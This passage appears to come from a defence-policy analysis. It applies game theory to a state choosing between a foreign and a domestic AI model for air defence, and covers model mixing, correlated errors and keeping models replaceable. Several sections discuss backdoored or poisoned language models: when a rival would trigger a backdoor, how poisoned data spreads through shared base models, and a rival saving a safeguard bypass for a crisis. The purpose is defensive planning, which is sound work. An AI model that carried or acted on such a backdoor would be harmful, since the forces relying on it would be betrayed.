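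Only the result of the draw has to stay secret. Conitzer (2016) explains in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* that a player in a zero-sum game loses nothing by announcing the odds, so the ministry could publish the 21 per cent. But randomising gains the state nothing if the rival learns which model the draw selected.

The rival may learn the result of the draw in time to prepare for it. If the chance of such a leak is 30 per cent, the state should still draw with the same odds and can expect about 27. If the chance is above roughly 53 per cent, the state does better to field the domestic model every time and accept 20.

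Military purchases are hard to hide because governments announce contracts, suppliers advertise them, and thousands of staff use the product. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (2017) notes that cybersecurity models often assume the attacker watches the defence and then reacts. The more realistic figure for a model bought under a public contract is therefore 20.

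The staff could regain some secrecy by buying both models openly, installing both, and later drawing lots to decide which one plans the defence. A rival would have to poison the training data before the developer trains the model, so it could not wait to see which model is drawn. This works only if both models are ready to use and the staff have practised with both.

Spying on the rival is worth even more than secrecy in this example. If the state knew what the rival had prepared, it would get 60 against a compromise and 100 against superior strength. A rival who knew the state was watching would choose the compromise, leaving the state with 60, which is 23.2 more than it gets when both sides choose in secret.

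### A share of the fleet is not always a coin toss

Instead of drawing a single model for all its radar posts, the state could put the foreign model in 21 per cent of posts and the domestic one in the rest. If the results at each post add up, and the rival cannot direct its attack at particular posts, the state again gets 36.8 on average per post. It no longer needs to keep the overall shares secret, because knowing them does not help the rival.

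In air defence, the overall result isn't the sum of the results at each post. In the earlier example of twenty posts, aircraft got through when five or more missed them. Suppose the rival has compromised the foreign model so that every post using it misses the raid, while each post with the domestic model has an independent 5 per cent chance of missing it. If one draw decides the model for all twenty posts, the aircraft get through about 21 per cent of the time, almost always because every post has the foreign model. If four posts permanently have the foreign model, the aircraft need only one miss among the other sixteen, and they get through 56 per cent of the time. With two such posts, they get through 6 per cent of the time.

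Keeping the foreign model at a fixed share of posts works better than choosing between the models by random draw if the rest of the force can absorb the loss of every foreign model at once. It works worse if the force can't absorb that loss, if the rival can find the foreign posts and fly past them, or if a single compromised copy can leak the position of every battery over a shared network. A permanent foreign share exposes the state to such a leak all the time, while a draw exposes it about one time in five.

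### Which assumptions matter most

The payoffs are guesses, but changing them one at a time shows which guesses deserve the most care.

| Assumption | Share for the foreign model | Value if the choice is secret | Value if the rival sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 21% | 36.8 | 20 |
| Domestic model worth 50 against a stronger rival | 6% | 53.1 | 50 |
| Compromised foreign model costs 20 instead of 50 | 25% | 40 | 20 |
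| Rival can afford both preparations | 0% | 20 | 20 |
| Rival can also compromise the domestic model, at −50 | 42% | 13.5 | −50 |

Improving the domestic model by thirty points raises the value of the game by 16.3 when the state's choice is secret. Reducing the damage from a compromised foreign model by thirty points raises it by only 3.2, because the state seldom uses that model. If the rival can see the choice, this reduction adds nothing. In this game, a state that can afford only one improvement should improve the domestic model.

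Improving the domestic model also lowers the value of secrecy, to only 3.1. Once the model is worth 60 against a stronger rival, the game has a saddle-point, *The Compleat Strategyst*'s term for a pair of choices where neither side can do better by changing only its own. The state could then announce its choice without losing anything.

The assumption that the rival can make only one preparation is the least secure. A large rival may well manage both, in which case the foreign model yields −50, the domestic one yields 20, and the state gains nothing by randomising. The assumption in the last row of the table, that a rival who attacks the domestic model leaves the foreign one working at 100, matters just as much. If the domestic model is as easy to compromise as the foreign one, neither is a good choice when the rival can see which one the state has picked.

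The zero-sum assumption also simplifies a good deal by leaving out reasons for the rival to show restraint. A war would harm both sides, and the rival may fear exposure if someone finds its backdoor.

### When a rival would use a backdoor

A rival with a working backdoor also has to decide when to use it, because it may work only once. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models that decision for any secret means of exploiting a weakness in an opponent's computers.

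The model depends on three quantities. The stakes are what the attacker would gain by acting now. Stealth, S, is the chance that a means of attack will still work next year if the attacker uses it today, and persistence, P, is that chance if the attacker waits. The attacker's best policy is to act only when the stakes reach a set threshold.

Let a be the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, G the average gain when they do, and d the weight the attacker gives to next year's gains compared with this year's. The value V of holding the backdoor is then

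V = a(G + dSV) + (1 − a)dPV

The first part covers years in which the attacker uses the backdoor and keeps it with probability S. The second covers years of waiting. Solving for V gives

V = aG / (1 − dP + ad(P − S))

For the air-defence case, suppose the chance of war is 5 per cent a year and d is 0.9. Suppose also that the backdoor is worth 100 to the rival in a war and 2 in an ordinary year, when it might spoil an exercise. The table compares saving the backdoor for war with using it every year.

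| Kind of backdoor | Persistence | Stealth | Value if saved for war | Value if used every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious once used, long-lived | 0.9 | 0.1 | 22.1 | 7.6 |
| Obvious once used, short-lived | 0.3 | 0.1 | 6.8 | 7.6 |
| Hard to notice, long-lived | 0.9 | 0.85 | 26.0 | 29.4 |

A backdoor that blinds every radar post belongs in the first row. If the rival triggered it, the staff would investigate at once and stop using the model, so the rival does best to wait for the war. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that waiting is better when stealth is low, persistence is high and the largest stakes are rare, and all three conditions hold here.

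If a rival would save a backdoor for a war, years without an attack are poor evidence that the model is safe. Suppose the staff start by thinking there is a 5 per cent chance that the model has a backdoor. If they expected the rival to use any backdoor about one year in three, ten quiet years would lower that estimate to about 0.1 per cent. If the rival is waiting for a war and none has come, ten quiet years lower it only slightly below 5 per cent, because nobody has found a backdoor by accident. Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders against judging their vulnerability by what they see while stakes are low.

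A backdoor that slightly slants a plan is closer to the last row. Officers may take the result for an ordinary mistake, so the rival can use the backdoor year after year. Its use would leave some signs, but they would be scattered among the model's unintended errors. Staff could look for them by recording the direction of each error and whom it would have helped.

The middle row suggests that replacing models often has a benefit. If a backdoor seldom survives into the next version, the rival gains slightly more by using it early, when it does less harm. This benefit disappears if the rival can put the backdoor into each new version, or if every version comes from the same compromised base.

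Stuxnet, the computer worm that temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, fits the model's predictions. The worm relied on four previously unknown software flaws, any of which someone might have fixed, so its persistence was probably low. Its designers hid it well enough to avoid detection for 17 months. Under the model, such a weapon is best used early, and the attackers seem to have used it early.

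In 2010, China halted rare-earth exports during a dispute with Japan over a detained fishing captain. Axelrod and Iliev think China should have saved the export halt for a more important dispute, so the case does not fit their model. A state therefore cannot assume that its rival will wait for the best moment. The model also assumes that the defender never reacts, and Axelrod and Iliev leave a game between two sides for later work.

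### A rival who made the model and one who broke in

A rival that made the model can compromise it cheaply, because it controls the weights and the training and can renew a backdoor in every release. It would probably still have money to invest in ordinary strength. For a rival's own model, then, the realistic row is the one in which the rival can afford both preparations, and the state should field the domestic model rather than choose at random.

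The maker has more to lose from discovery, however. If someone traced a backdoor to a Chinese developer, customers worldwide would have a reason to drop that developer's models, and perhaps those of its competitors too. This risk may deter a commercial company, but less so if the state's security services order the change or if the flaw looks like an accident.

A developer who wanted to hide sabotage could blame some faults on censorship. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, which argues for restrictions on Chinese models, cites two findings about DeepSeek's R1. The security company CrowdStrike found that the model was up to 50% more likely to write seriously insecure code when a request touched on subjects that are politically sensitive in China. Estonia's foreign intelligence service found that it distorted facts about the Baltic states. Either result could come from censorship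 rules that affected other answers.

A rival that breaks into an ally's supplier has a harder job, because it must get past the supplier's defences and stay hidden, and it may lose its backdoor when the supplier retrains the model or cleans its data. The original game, in which the rival must choose one preparation, fits this case better. If the backdoor is discovered, the supplier takes much of the blame, and the rival can deny involvement.

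A rival with a backdoor in the ally's model may also be able to use it against the ally's own forces, which are a more valuable target than a medium-sized state's air defences. Using the backdoor against the smaller state would warn the ally, so the rival has a reason to hold back. This gives the smaller state some protection in a dispute with the rival alone, but almost none in a war that also involves the ally.

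An outsider can also publish a tampered copy of an honest developer's model. War on the Rocks, a defence website, reports that by April 2025 the security firm Protect AI had identified more than 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. These files are not proven attacks. A state can avoid most of this danger by getting the model directly from its developer and checking its digital fingerprint.

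### The ally as a third player

The ally that supplies the foreign model wants the state to be strong enough to resist the rival, but it may also want the state's support on trade or its cooperation against a third country. It can use its control over the model to press for either.

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, trace such power to global networks for money and information, which tend to grow around a few hubs that nearly everyone else has to pass through. A government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, describes the result as a bargaining advantage.

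To exploit a network, a government needs legal authority over its hub and domestic institutions that let it use that authority. The United States could monitor the networks that banks use to send payment messages, and cut others off from them, as long as its allies agreed. It could monitor the internet without its allies' agreement, but Farrell and Newman found that it had no domestic institutions for cutting other states off.

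An ally's closed model allows both effects. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the June 2026 order as the closing of a chokepoint. Washington didn't need any ally's consent because the developer was American. Self-hosting an open-weight model prevents both effects, though the ally can still withhold the next release.

An ally that controls access to the model can set conditions. Woodward and Rogoyski expect governments to ask for security commitments, purchases or limits on technology cooperation with China in return for continued access, and they say the United Arab Emirates accepted such terms. A state that does so might keep its model but lose some freedom in its foreign policy, a loss the game's payoffs do not include.

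#### Whether reputation restrains the ally

Unlike a stealthy attack, cutting off a customer is visible to everyone. China controlled 97 per cent of world rare-earth exports when it cut off Japan, which released the captain within three days. Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere, and China could not use the same threat again. In Axelrod and Iliev's model, a supplier with this kind of power therefore does best to save it for something very important.

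The possibility of a cut-off can be enough to drive customers away. Woodward and Rogoyski give the example of satellite navigation. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny it in a crisis, and Russia, China and even Europe, a US ally throughout, together spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems.

An ally that cares about future customers has good reason not to cut anyone off lightly, but the official who signs the order may not bear the loss. Reputation restrains a supplier only if its government weighs the lost trust before acting. American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, yet Woodward and Rogoyski note that the June order went ahead. At first, the order made no exception for allies.

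The rival can also try to exploit the ally's power to switch off the stronger model. A reported way around a model's safeguards prompted the June order. A rival that found such a weakness could keep it secret until a crisis and then publish it, hoping that the ally's government would switch the model off for everyone. The rival would not need access to the model's training to do this. The state can protect itself by keeping a fallback ready and by asking the ally to agree in advance how it would handle such a report in wartime.

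With three players, the best plan also depends on who sides with whom. *The Compleat Strategyst* avoids such games because of the "vagaries of coalitions". For the air-defence staff, the most important case is a war in which the ally stays neutral or wants an early settlement. The state would then face an enemy who may have compromised the model and a supplier who may withdraw it.

### Three ways to exploit a cautious state

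A state that always picks the trusted domestic model is predictable, and a rival can plan around that.

#### Attacking during the switch

Changing models leaves a force weaker for a while. Officers have to learn the new model's habits, engineers have to connect it to the radar feeds, and early faults appear only once the model is in use. A rival who knows when the change will happen has a temporary advantage. In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, this advantage has low persistence, so the rival does better to use it soon, even for modest stakes.

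The state can respond by keeping the old model in service until the new one has passed the same exercises, while officers keep practising without either. The foreign model could still be compromised during this overlap, so its plans need closer checking, especially where they differ from the domestic model's. The ministry should also keep the date of the change secret and avoid switching models during a crisis. If intelligence officers find strong evidence of a backdoor, there is no time for an overlap, and the force has to rely on the fallback at once.

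#### Attacking the domestic model

A rival who is sure the state will use the domestic model can study it, poison its training data or recruit someone in the laboratory. A small developer may have few people to look for such attacks, and far fewer outsiders test its model than test a famous one. These risks are absent from the original game, where the domestic model's only problem is its weakness.

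The table of assumptions shows that if an attack on the domestic model can reduce the state's payoff to −50, the secret game is worth only 13.5 and the foreign model's share doubles to 42 per cent. If testing and human review keep the payoff from such an attack at 20 or higher, the rival does no better by attacking than by building up its strength, and the original answer does not change. The state should therefore test its own model at least as hard as a foreign one, and invite allied teams to attack its own model.

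Testers should also be unpredictable. *Hardware Trojan Detection Game* (2017) models a similar contest, in which an attacker picks one type of malicious circuit to hide in a chip and a defender picks a limited set of types to test for. Suppose there are ten equally harmful kinds of backdoor and time to test for four. If the testers always choose the same four and the rival finds out, the rival will use one of the others and they will miss it. If they draw four at random for each inspection, they have a 40 per cent chance of testing for the one the rival used.

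#### Giving strong models away

A rival can also make the domestic option unprofitable by releasing a strong model for free. Few companies at home will then pay a local developer for a weaker one. That leaves the developer with less money for its next model, and the armed forces eventually lose the trusted option.

There is evidence that free Chinese models spread widely. Brookings estimates that they offer roughly 90 per cent of the capability of an American model at a fraction of the cost. Another article in Just Security reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in monthly and total downloads on Hugging Face. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* claims that they are also displacing America's own open-source developers, but gives no figures. Downloads alone do not establish displacement, since many may come from people who would never have paid for a model.

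Free foreign models can hurt local developers even when no rival planned it, since a company may publish its weights to win users or recruit engineers. They also help some local developers, who can adapt a strong base model cheaply instead of training their own. This keeps those developers in business, but the armed forces are still left with a foreign base model.

Other countries willingly closed their own rare-earth production in favour of cheaper Chinese supplies, and rebuilt it only after those supplies were cut off. A developer of free models could likewise stop releasing them once its competitors had gone, or attach conditions. Kimi K3's licence already requires larger companies that sell access to models to make a separate agreement with Moonshot, according to Just Security.

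The obvious response is to ban the rival's models, which would help domestic developers sell but deny everyone else a cheap and useful product. CEPA, a Washington research institute, describes a reported White House proposal to ban Chinese open-weight models to protect American firms, and reports the view that a ban would benefit only the makers of expensive closed models. The Atlantic Council calls such a ban imprudent and short-sighted. The case for a ban is even weaker in a medium-sized state, where companies might switch to an American product and leave the local developer no better off.

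A defence ministry can instead pay for the domestic model through a long contract that doesn't depend on civilian sales. The game gives a rough idea of what that is worth. If the domestic developer declined until its model's value against a stronger rival fell from 20 to 0, the state would lose 8.3 points when its choice is secret and 20 when the rival can see it. The ministry can still let offices use free foreign models for routine work. A developer with guaranteed money may stop improving its model, so the contract should depend on test results.

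### What deterrence requires

The state would rather prevent a raid than defeat one, and prevention depends more on what the rival believes than on the facts. Suppose the rival attacks only if it expects to hold the state's result below 30. If it sees that the state is using the foreign model, it can prepare to compromise it and expect a result of −50. If it sees the original domestic model, it can build up its strength and expect 20. Both results are below 30, so the rival attacks whether it expects to face a force it can outmatch or one that may not obey its commanders.

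Choosing between the two models by secret draw gives an average of 36.8, which is just enough to deter this rival, but the deterrence is fragile. A rival that has prepared a compromise of the foreign model still has about one chance in five of facing that model and winning heavily, and a reckless government might take that chance. The rival might also attack as soon as a spy reports which model is in use. The improved domestic model is worth at least 50 even when the rival knows it is in use, so it deters without secrecy.

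A rival may also attack because it believes its backdoor can still blind the radar posts, even though the staff removed the compromised model months earlier. The staff would win that battle, but deterrence would have failed. Quietly fixing a weakness is therefore not always enough. The state may want the rival to see that it has changed models, or that its crews regularly defend the country with every model switched off.

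The advice to keep the choice secret came from a zero-sum game, but where both sides would lose from a war, such openness can help by making a commitment visible. Conitzer gives a small game in which a player gets 1 if both sides choose at the same time, 2 if she can first commit to an action that the other side sees, and almost 2.5 if she can commit to the right odds of taking each action. She must be unable to take the commitment back, because the other side would ignore a mere promise.

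The air-defence staff should therefore show the rival what would discourage an attack and hide what would help one. They can let the rival watch exercises in which crews work without the model, and they can announce that two models are installed. They should keep secret which model is in use on a given day, which backdoors they test for, and when they plan to replace either model.

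## Evidence on mixing models and keeping them replaceable

A ministry that dislikes both the foreign and the domestic model may hope to avoid choosing between them by asking several models the same question and comparing the answers, or by building its systems so that staff can replace one model with another. Comparing answers helps only if the models fail on different questions. Being able to replace a model is useful only if someone notices in time that it needs replacing.

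### What a second model adds

Suppose two warning models each miss 5 per cent of raids. If their failures are independent, both miss the same raid 0.25 per cent of the time (0.05 × 0.05). If the failures are linked, statisticians measure the link with a correlation, r, which is 0 for independent failures and 1 for models that always fail together. For two models that each fail with probability p, the chance that both fail is

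p² + r × p(1 − p)

With a correlation of 0.5, both models miss about 2.6 per cent of raids, ten times as many as independence would give.

| Correlation | Both models fail | Only one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 9.5% |
| 0.39 | 2.1% | 5.8% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 4.8% |
| 1 | 5% | 0% |

The last column is the share of raids on which the crew would see the models disagree. That share falls as the correlation rises, so a commander who is reassured by agreement will have the most confidence in the least protective pair of models.

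### Separately written programs

Engineers had this idea long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams separately write programs for the same task, and the programs vote on each output. The best-known test of whether such programs fail independently is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), which used a task close to the air-defence example. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that reads radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before running on a million random cases.

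Six of the programs never failed, and all but four were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Yet two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened in about 127 cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that compares this experiment with a recent repeat. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles gives the same result as comparing the angles, which is false when a computer rounds the numbers. Students at both universities made the same mistakes, although they had worked separately.

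Some advocates of N-version programming attacked the result, and the two researchers answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had misdescribed their work. They wrote that the result might not extend to other programs, and that using several versions could still be useful, though less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents built on 23 models. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced programs that passed the entry tests. These programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many contained the same mistake about the smallest circle that can enclose three points.

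Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one very bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the single-program average. Without it, the average single program failed about 173 times, so the gain over an ordinary program was much smaller. Voting protects well against one bad member, but the worst groups of three still failed in 419 cases because at least two of their members made the same mistake.

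### Correlated errors in language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 350 models. On one public set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing. On another set, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend. If this trend continues, a second model will add less protection as both models improve.

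Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation directly. The study put 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another to nine models from seven developers in the United States, China and France. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, a little below the 0.5 assumed above. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

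n / (1 + (n − 1)r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

The nine models gave about as much information as two independent ones. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise this above about 2.6 independent models. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 per cent of the time.

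Some of those errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct. The models' mistakes could therefore look more alike than they would on questions with a definite answer. The correlation also varied a lot between pairs, from 0.16 to 0.60, so the choice of partner matters more than the number of models. If the two warning models were as different as the least similar pair, 1 per cent of raids would get past both, compared with 3.1 per cent if they were as alike as the most similar pair.

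#### Does a mixture beat the best model?

In most of these tests, a panel of models does not beat its best member. Kohli's panel scored 72.0 per cent on one set of questions and its best member 71.8, but on two similar sets the best member beat the panel. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98 per cent of the questions, but the vote did not always select it. An air-defence staff that averages the outputs of a strong foreign model and a weaker domestic one should not expect the result to be more capable than the foreign model alone.

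*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among three programs achieved 43 per cent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, but only 27 per cent when all three programs came from the same model. Changing the wording of the request made little difference, so asking one model the same question in three ways is a poor substitute for asking three models. Failures also overlapped more on extreme inputs than on ordinary ones, which is a concern for air defence, where the most important raid may be one that nobody has seen before.

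In this study the stronger models failed in more distinctive ways, which is the opposite of what Kim and colleagues found. The tasks may explain the difference, because writing a program leaves more room for different mistakes than picking one of four answers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that, on estimation questions, small models from the same family were not clearly more alike in their errors than unrelated ones. Neither a model's maker nor its strength reliably predicts whether it will pair well with another.

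The staff would have to measure how often the models fail together on their own exercises. In 400 exercises with known answers, two models that each fail 5 per cent of the time would fail together about once if their failures were independent and about ten times if the correlation were 0.5. That many exercises is enough to tell a good pair from a bad one, but not to assess the risk of very rare disasters. Butler and Finelli argue in a NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that experiments cannot justify assuming independence where failures must be extremely rare. To show with 95 per cent confidence that two models fail together less than once in a million cases, the staff would need about three million cases without a joint failure.

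### Why models with different flags share weaknesses

Most developers collect text from the same public web, so their models learn the same common errors, and a page that a rival has poisoned can reach all of them. An American model and a French one could therefore respond to the same trigger, even if their developers never worked together.

Two national models may also share a base model. If two European countries both build on Google's Gemma, a backdoor in Gemma would probably survive in both models. Their air forces might then compare the models' answers and be reassured when they match, even though the match comes from the shared original weights.

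Developers also train models on other models' answers, as DeepSeek did with its versions of Meta's Llama. The trained model picks up the other model's ordinary mistakes and political slant. It is less likely to pick up a backdoor, because the copied answers will seldom include the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues' detection method relies on this.

A buyer may not know that two models are related. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, though they knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A ministry that bought both models to get two independent opinions would in effect have got one. Ministries should ask each supplier which base model it used and which models' answers it used in training, then compare the models' errors in case the supplier's account is incomplete.

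Completely unrelated models can still fail together if they read the same false radar report. No choice of models protects against that.

### Mixing as a protection against backdoors

The measured correlations concern ordinary mistakes. A backdoor in one model does not make an unrelated model fail, so comparing answers may work better against sabotage than against ordinary mistakes. If the foreign model has a 3 per cent chance of containing a backdoor and the domestic one an independent 1 per cent chance, the chance that both contain one is 0.03 per cent. A rival who knows that the state uses both models can try to compromise both, but that takes more resources than compromising one.

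Comparing two models' answers works best when the answers are short. A radar crew could sound the alarm if either model reports an aircraft, so a rival would need a backdoor in both models to suppress the alarm. This would also produce more false alarms. If a post handles 10,000 messages a day and each model wrongly flags one in a thousand, the crew could get nearly twenty false alarms a day instead of ten.

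Answers about battery placement are harder to compare, because two sound models may propose different good plans, so a disagreement is weak evidence of sabotage. The staff could instead show both models the same plan and ask which direction of approach it defends least well. If one model answers north and the other rates the north as safe, an officer can investigate that specific disagreement.

Each extra model that reads secret data could also leak it. If three models each have an independent 3 per cent chance of leaking, the chance that at least one does is 8.7 per cent (1 − 0.97³). A state that mixes models to catch bad advice should therefore keep all of them on machines without an outside connection.

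### A layer owned by the state

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, a March 2026 proposal by Peng Wei and Wesley Shu, describes how a state could make models replaceable. State-owned software would label incoming data with its source, choose which model handles each question, convert every answer into a common format and check it against the state's own limits. An authorised person would have to approve any action with serious consequences before it happened. The software would also record which model and version gave each answer and what people changed, so staff could trace a mistake or return to an earlier version.

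The common format keeps the rest of the system from depending on one supplier's way of doing things. Allies could also work together with different models, as long as their software could exchange data. Wei and Shu suggest testing any purchase by asking whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification.

Wei and Shu's proposal is conceptual and reports no experiment. They withhold its detailed methods as commercial property, which makes it hard for others to test. They also leave for later the question of how to measure a system's ability to survive a swap, including under deception or with poor communications.

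In practice, the state would have less control than promised. If a model is closed, its developer still decides what it refuses and when a new version replaces the old one, and the state's software can only send the question elsewhere. The software also adds a common point of failure, because a rival who got into it could misdirect questions or alter answers from every model. It therefore needs at least as much protection as the models.

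#### Britain's first contracts

Britain has started to pay for parts of such a system. In December 2026, the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) announced two contracts, the first from a £180 million programme for British AI companies. Arondite, a defence technology company, will receive £3.1 million for Sovereign Harness, which extends the company's mission-coordination software, Cobalt. The Royal Navy, the UK Commando Force and 16 Air Assault Brigade already use Cobalt. The project is meant to let the armed forces swap models from many suppliers without replacing the systems underneath.

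Doubleword, founded by university researchers, will receive £2 million over 18 months to give the government access to leading open-weight models on British machines. Doubleword aims to halve the cost of each unit of output. The contract is for general government use, but the same approach could give a military system models that no foreign supplier can switch off.

Both contracts fund development, so they show what Britain wants but not yet whether it works. The companies keep the intellectual property they create. Wei and Shu want the state to own the layer that controls the models, while Britain is buying it from Arondite, a company with 80 employees. The armed forces hope to avoid depending on a model developer, but they could come to depend on Arondite in much the same way. Britain would reduce that risk by securing the right to run and change the software if Arondite failed or a foreign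 buyer took it over.

Keeping a model replaceable takes suitable contract terms as well as software. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, points out that Britain's standard defence contract terms were not designed for training data or model weights. It recommends that a neutral third party hold copies of both in case a supplier fails or refuses access. It also recommends that contracts name a successor in advance, require notice before a withdrawal and oblige the supplier to provide tools for moving to another model. A small British developer might agree to all of this, but the developer of a leading closed model has little reason to deposit its weights for one medium-sized customer.

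### What swapping can and cannot prevent

Keeping models replaceable helps most against the risk that the foreign model is withdrawn. In the earlier calculation, the air-defence staff lost 40 points if this happened, because the foreign model was worth 100 and their fallback only 60. If they keep the trusted domestic model ready, worth 80, they lose only 20. This halves the expected loss, from 2 points to 1 if the chance of withdrawal is 5 per cent, and from 16 to 8 if it is 40 per cent, as in a war that the ally opposes.

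Those figures assume the staff can use the domestic model well on the first day. Officers who have not used it for a year might get only 50 points from it, less than they would get from an older fallback they know. The staff should therefore run whole exercises on the fallback, some unannounced, since the June 2026 order gave users no warning. The replacement should also come from outside the first supplier's country, because one government can restrict several of its developers at once.

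Refusals are easy to handle the same way, since staff can see them. In the earlier example, a foreign model that declined a quarter of the questions was worth 75. If the software passes those questions to the domestic model, the pair is worth 95 (75 + a quarter of 80), more than either alone. A slanted answer is harder to handle, because there is no signal for the software to pass the question to another model.

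How much being able to replace a model helps against a backdoor depends on how fast the harm comes. Suppose a backdoor slants the staff's plans throughout a thirty-day campaign and does 300 points of harm at a steady rate. If the staff discover it after ten days and switch to the domestic model, they suffer 100 points of harm and then get two-thirds of the domestic model's 80 points. Their total is −47 instead of −300, and the break-even probability rises from 5 to about 14 per cent. But if the backdoor blinds every radar post during the first raid, the damage is complete before anyone can replace the model, so the break-even probability for the warning system stays at 1 per cent.

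#### The price of being ready to swap

Every swap reduces performance for a while, even if it goes to plan, because officers need time to get used to the new model. If performance is 30 points lower than usual for the first two weeks after a swap, two swaps a year lower the year's average by 2.3 points. That loss is acceptable in peacetime, but if a raid came during those two weeks, performance would be the full 30 points lower. A common format can also waste capability if the software supports only the functions that all the models share.

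Keeping several models ready requires more testing. Suppose the staff keep three models ready, each developer releases a new version every three months, and a full test occupies one team for six weeks. Testing all twelve versions each year would take one team 72 weeks, so the staff would need a second team or would have to skip some versions.

CSIS recommends a faster route for routine updates, such as retraining a model on fresh data from the same kind of operation. This would save a lot of work, but it could help a rival who can influence the data. Souly and colleagues planted backdoors with a few hundred poisoned examples, and retraining on battlefield data might let in that many. The faster route should at least include checking the new data and comparing the updated model's answers with the previous version's.

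### Dividing the work between two models

A state can also give each model the tasks that suit it, without having them check each other. Suppose the air-defence staff host an ally's open-weight model with a 3 per cent chance of being compromised. Their domestic model, from a well-guarded laboratory, has a 1 per cent chance. The table applies the break-even formula to five tasks, using invented values.

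| Task | Value of foreign model | Value of domestic model | Harm if compromised | Break-even chance for the foreign model | Model to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising public reports | 100 | 80 | 0 | 20.8% | Foreign |
| Leave rosters | 100 | 98 | 0 | 3.0% | Either |
| Draft plans that officers review for hours | 100 | 80 | 300 | 6.0% | Foreign |
| Moving batteries during a raid | 100 | 80 | 1,000 | 2.8% | Domestic |
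| Warning of attack | 100 | 80 | 1,900 | 2.0% | Domestic |

If the five tasks matter equally, this division scores about 82 points per task on average after allowing for the risk of compromise, compared with 78 for the foreign model alone and 76 for the domestic one. The stronger model handles work that people can check and undo, and the trusted one handles work where a hidden failure would be disastrous. For leave rosters, the gap between the models is so small that staff can use whichever is more convenient.

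The row for draft plans is the most doubtful, because its harm figure of 300 depends on officers reviewing the plans properly. If they start approving plans without reading them, the harm could approach that of decisions made during a raid, and the work should then move to the domestic model.

#### When advice crosses from one task to another

The table treats the five tasks as separate, but an error in one can affect another. Suppose the foreign model summarises reports of aircraft gathering at the rival's bases and wrongly describes the build-up as a routine exercise. The staff lower the alert level and make the warning system less sensitive to avoid false alarms. The domestic model then classifies the first attacking aircraft as strays. The foreign model's error caused this failure, even though the domestic model worked as intended.

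This can remove the benefit of the division. If half of all compromises in the foreign model carry over to the warning system, the chance of a disastrous failure in that system rises from 1 to about 2.5 per cent. The domestic model's value for that task then falls from 60 to 31, below the 40 the foreign model would give if it did the job itself. The domestic model keeps its advantage only if fewer than about a third of compromises carry over.

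The staff can reduce the carry-over by giving the domestic model the original reports instead of the foreign model's summaries. The source labels in Wei and Shu's design would help the software keep the foreign model's text out of the warning system. The domestic laboratory needs a similar rule, since its engineers may use foreign models to write code or produce training examples.

Software cannot stop an officer from remembering a summary he read that morning, so someone who has not seen the summaries should read the original reports before any change to the alert level. The staff should also judge each task by the decisions that depend on it. A summary of public reports that helps set the alert level belongs with the warning system, even if writing it looks routine.
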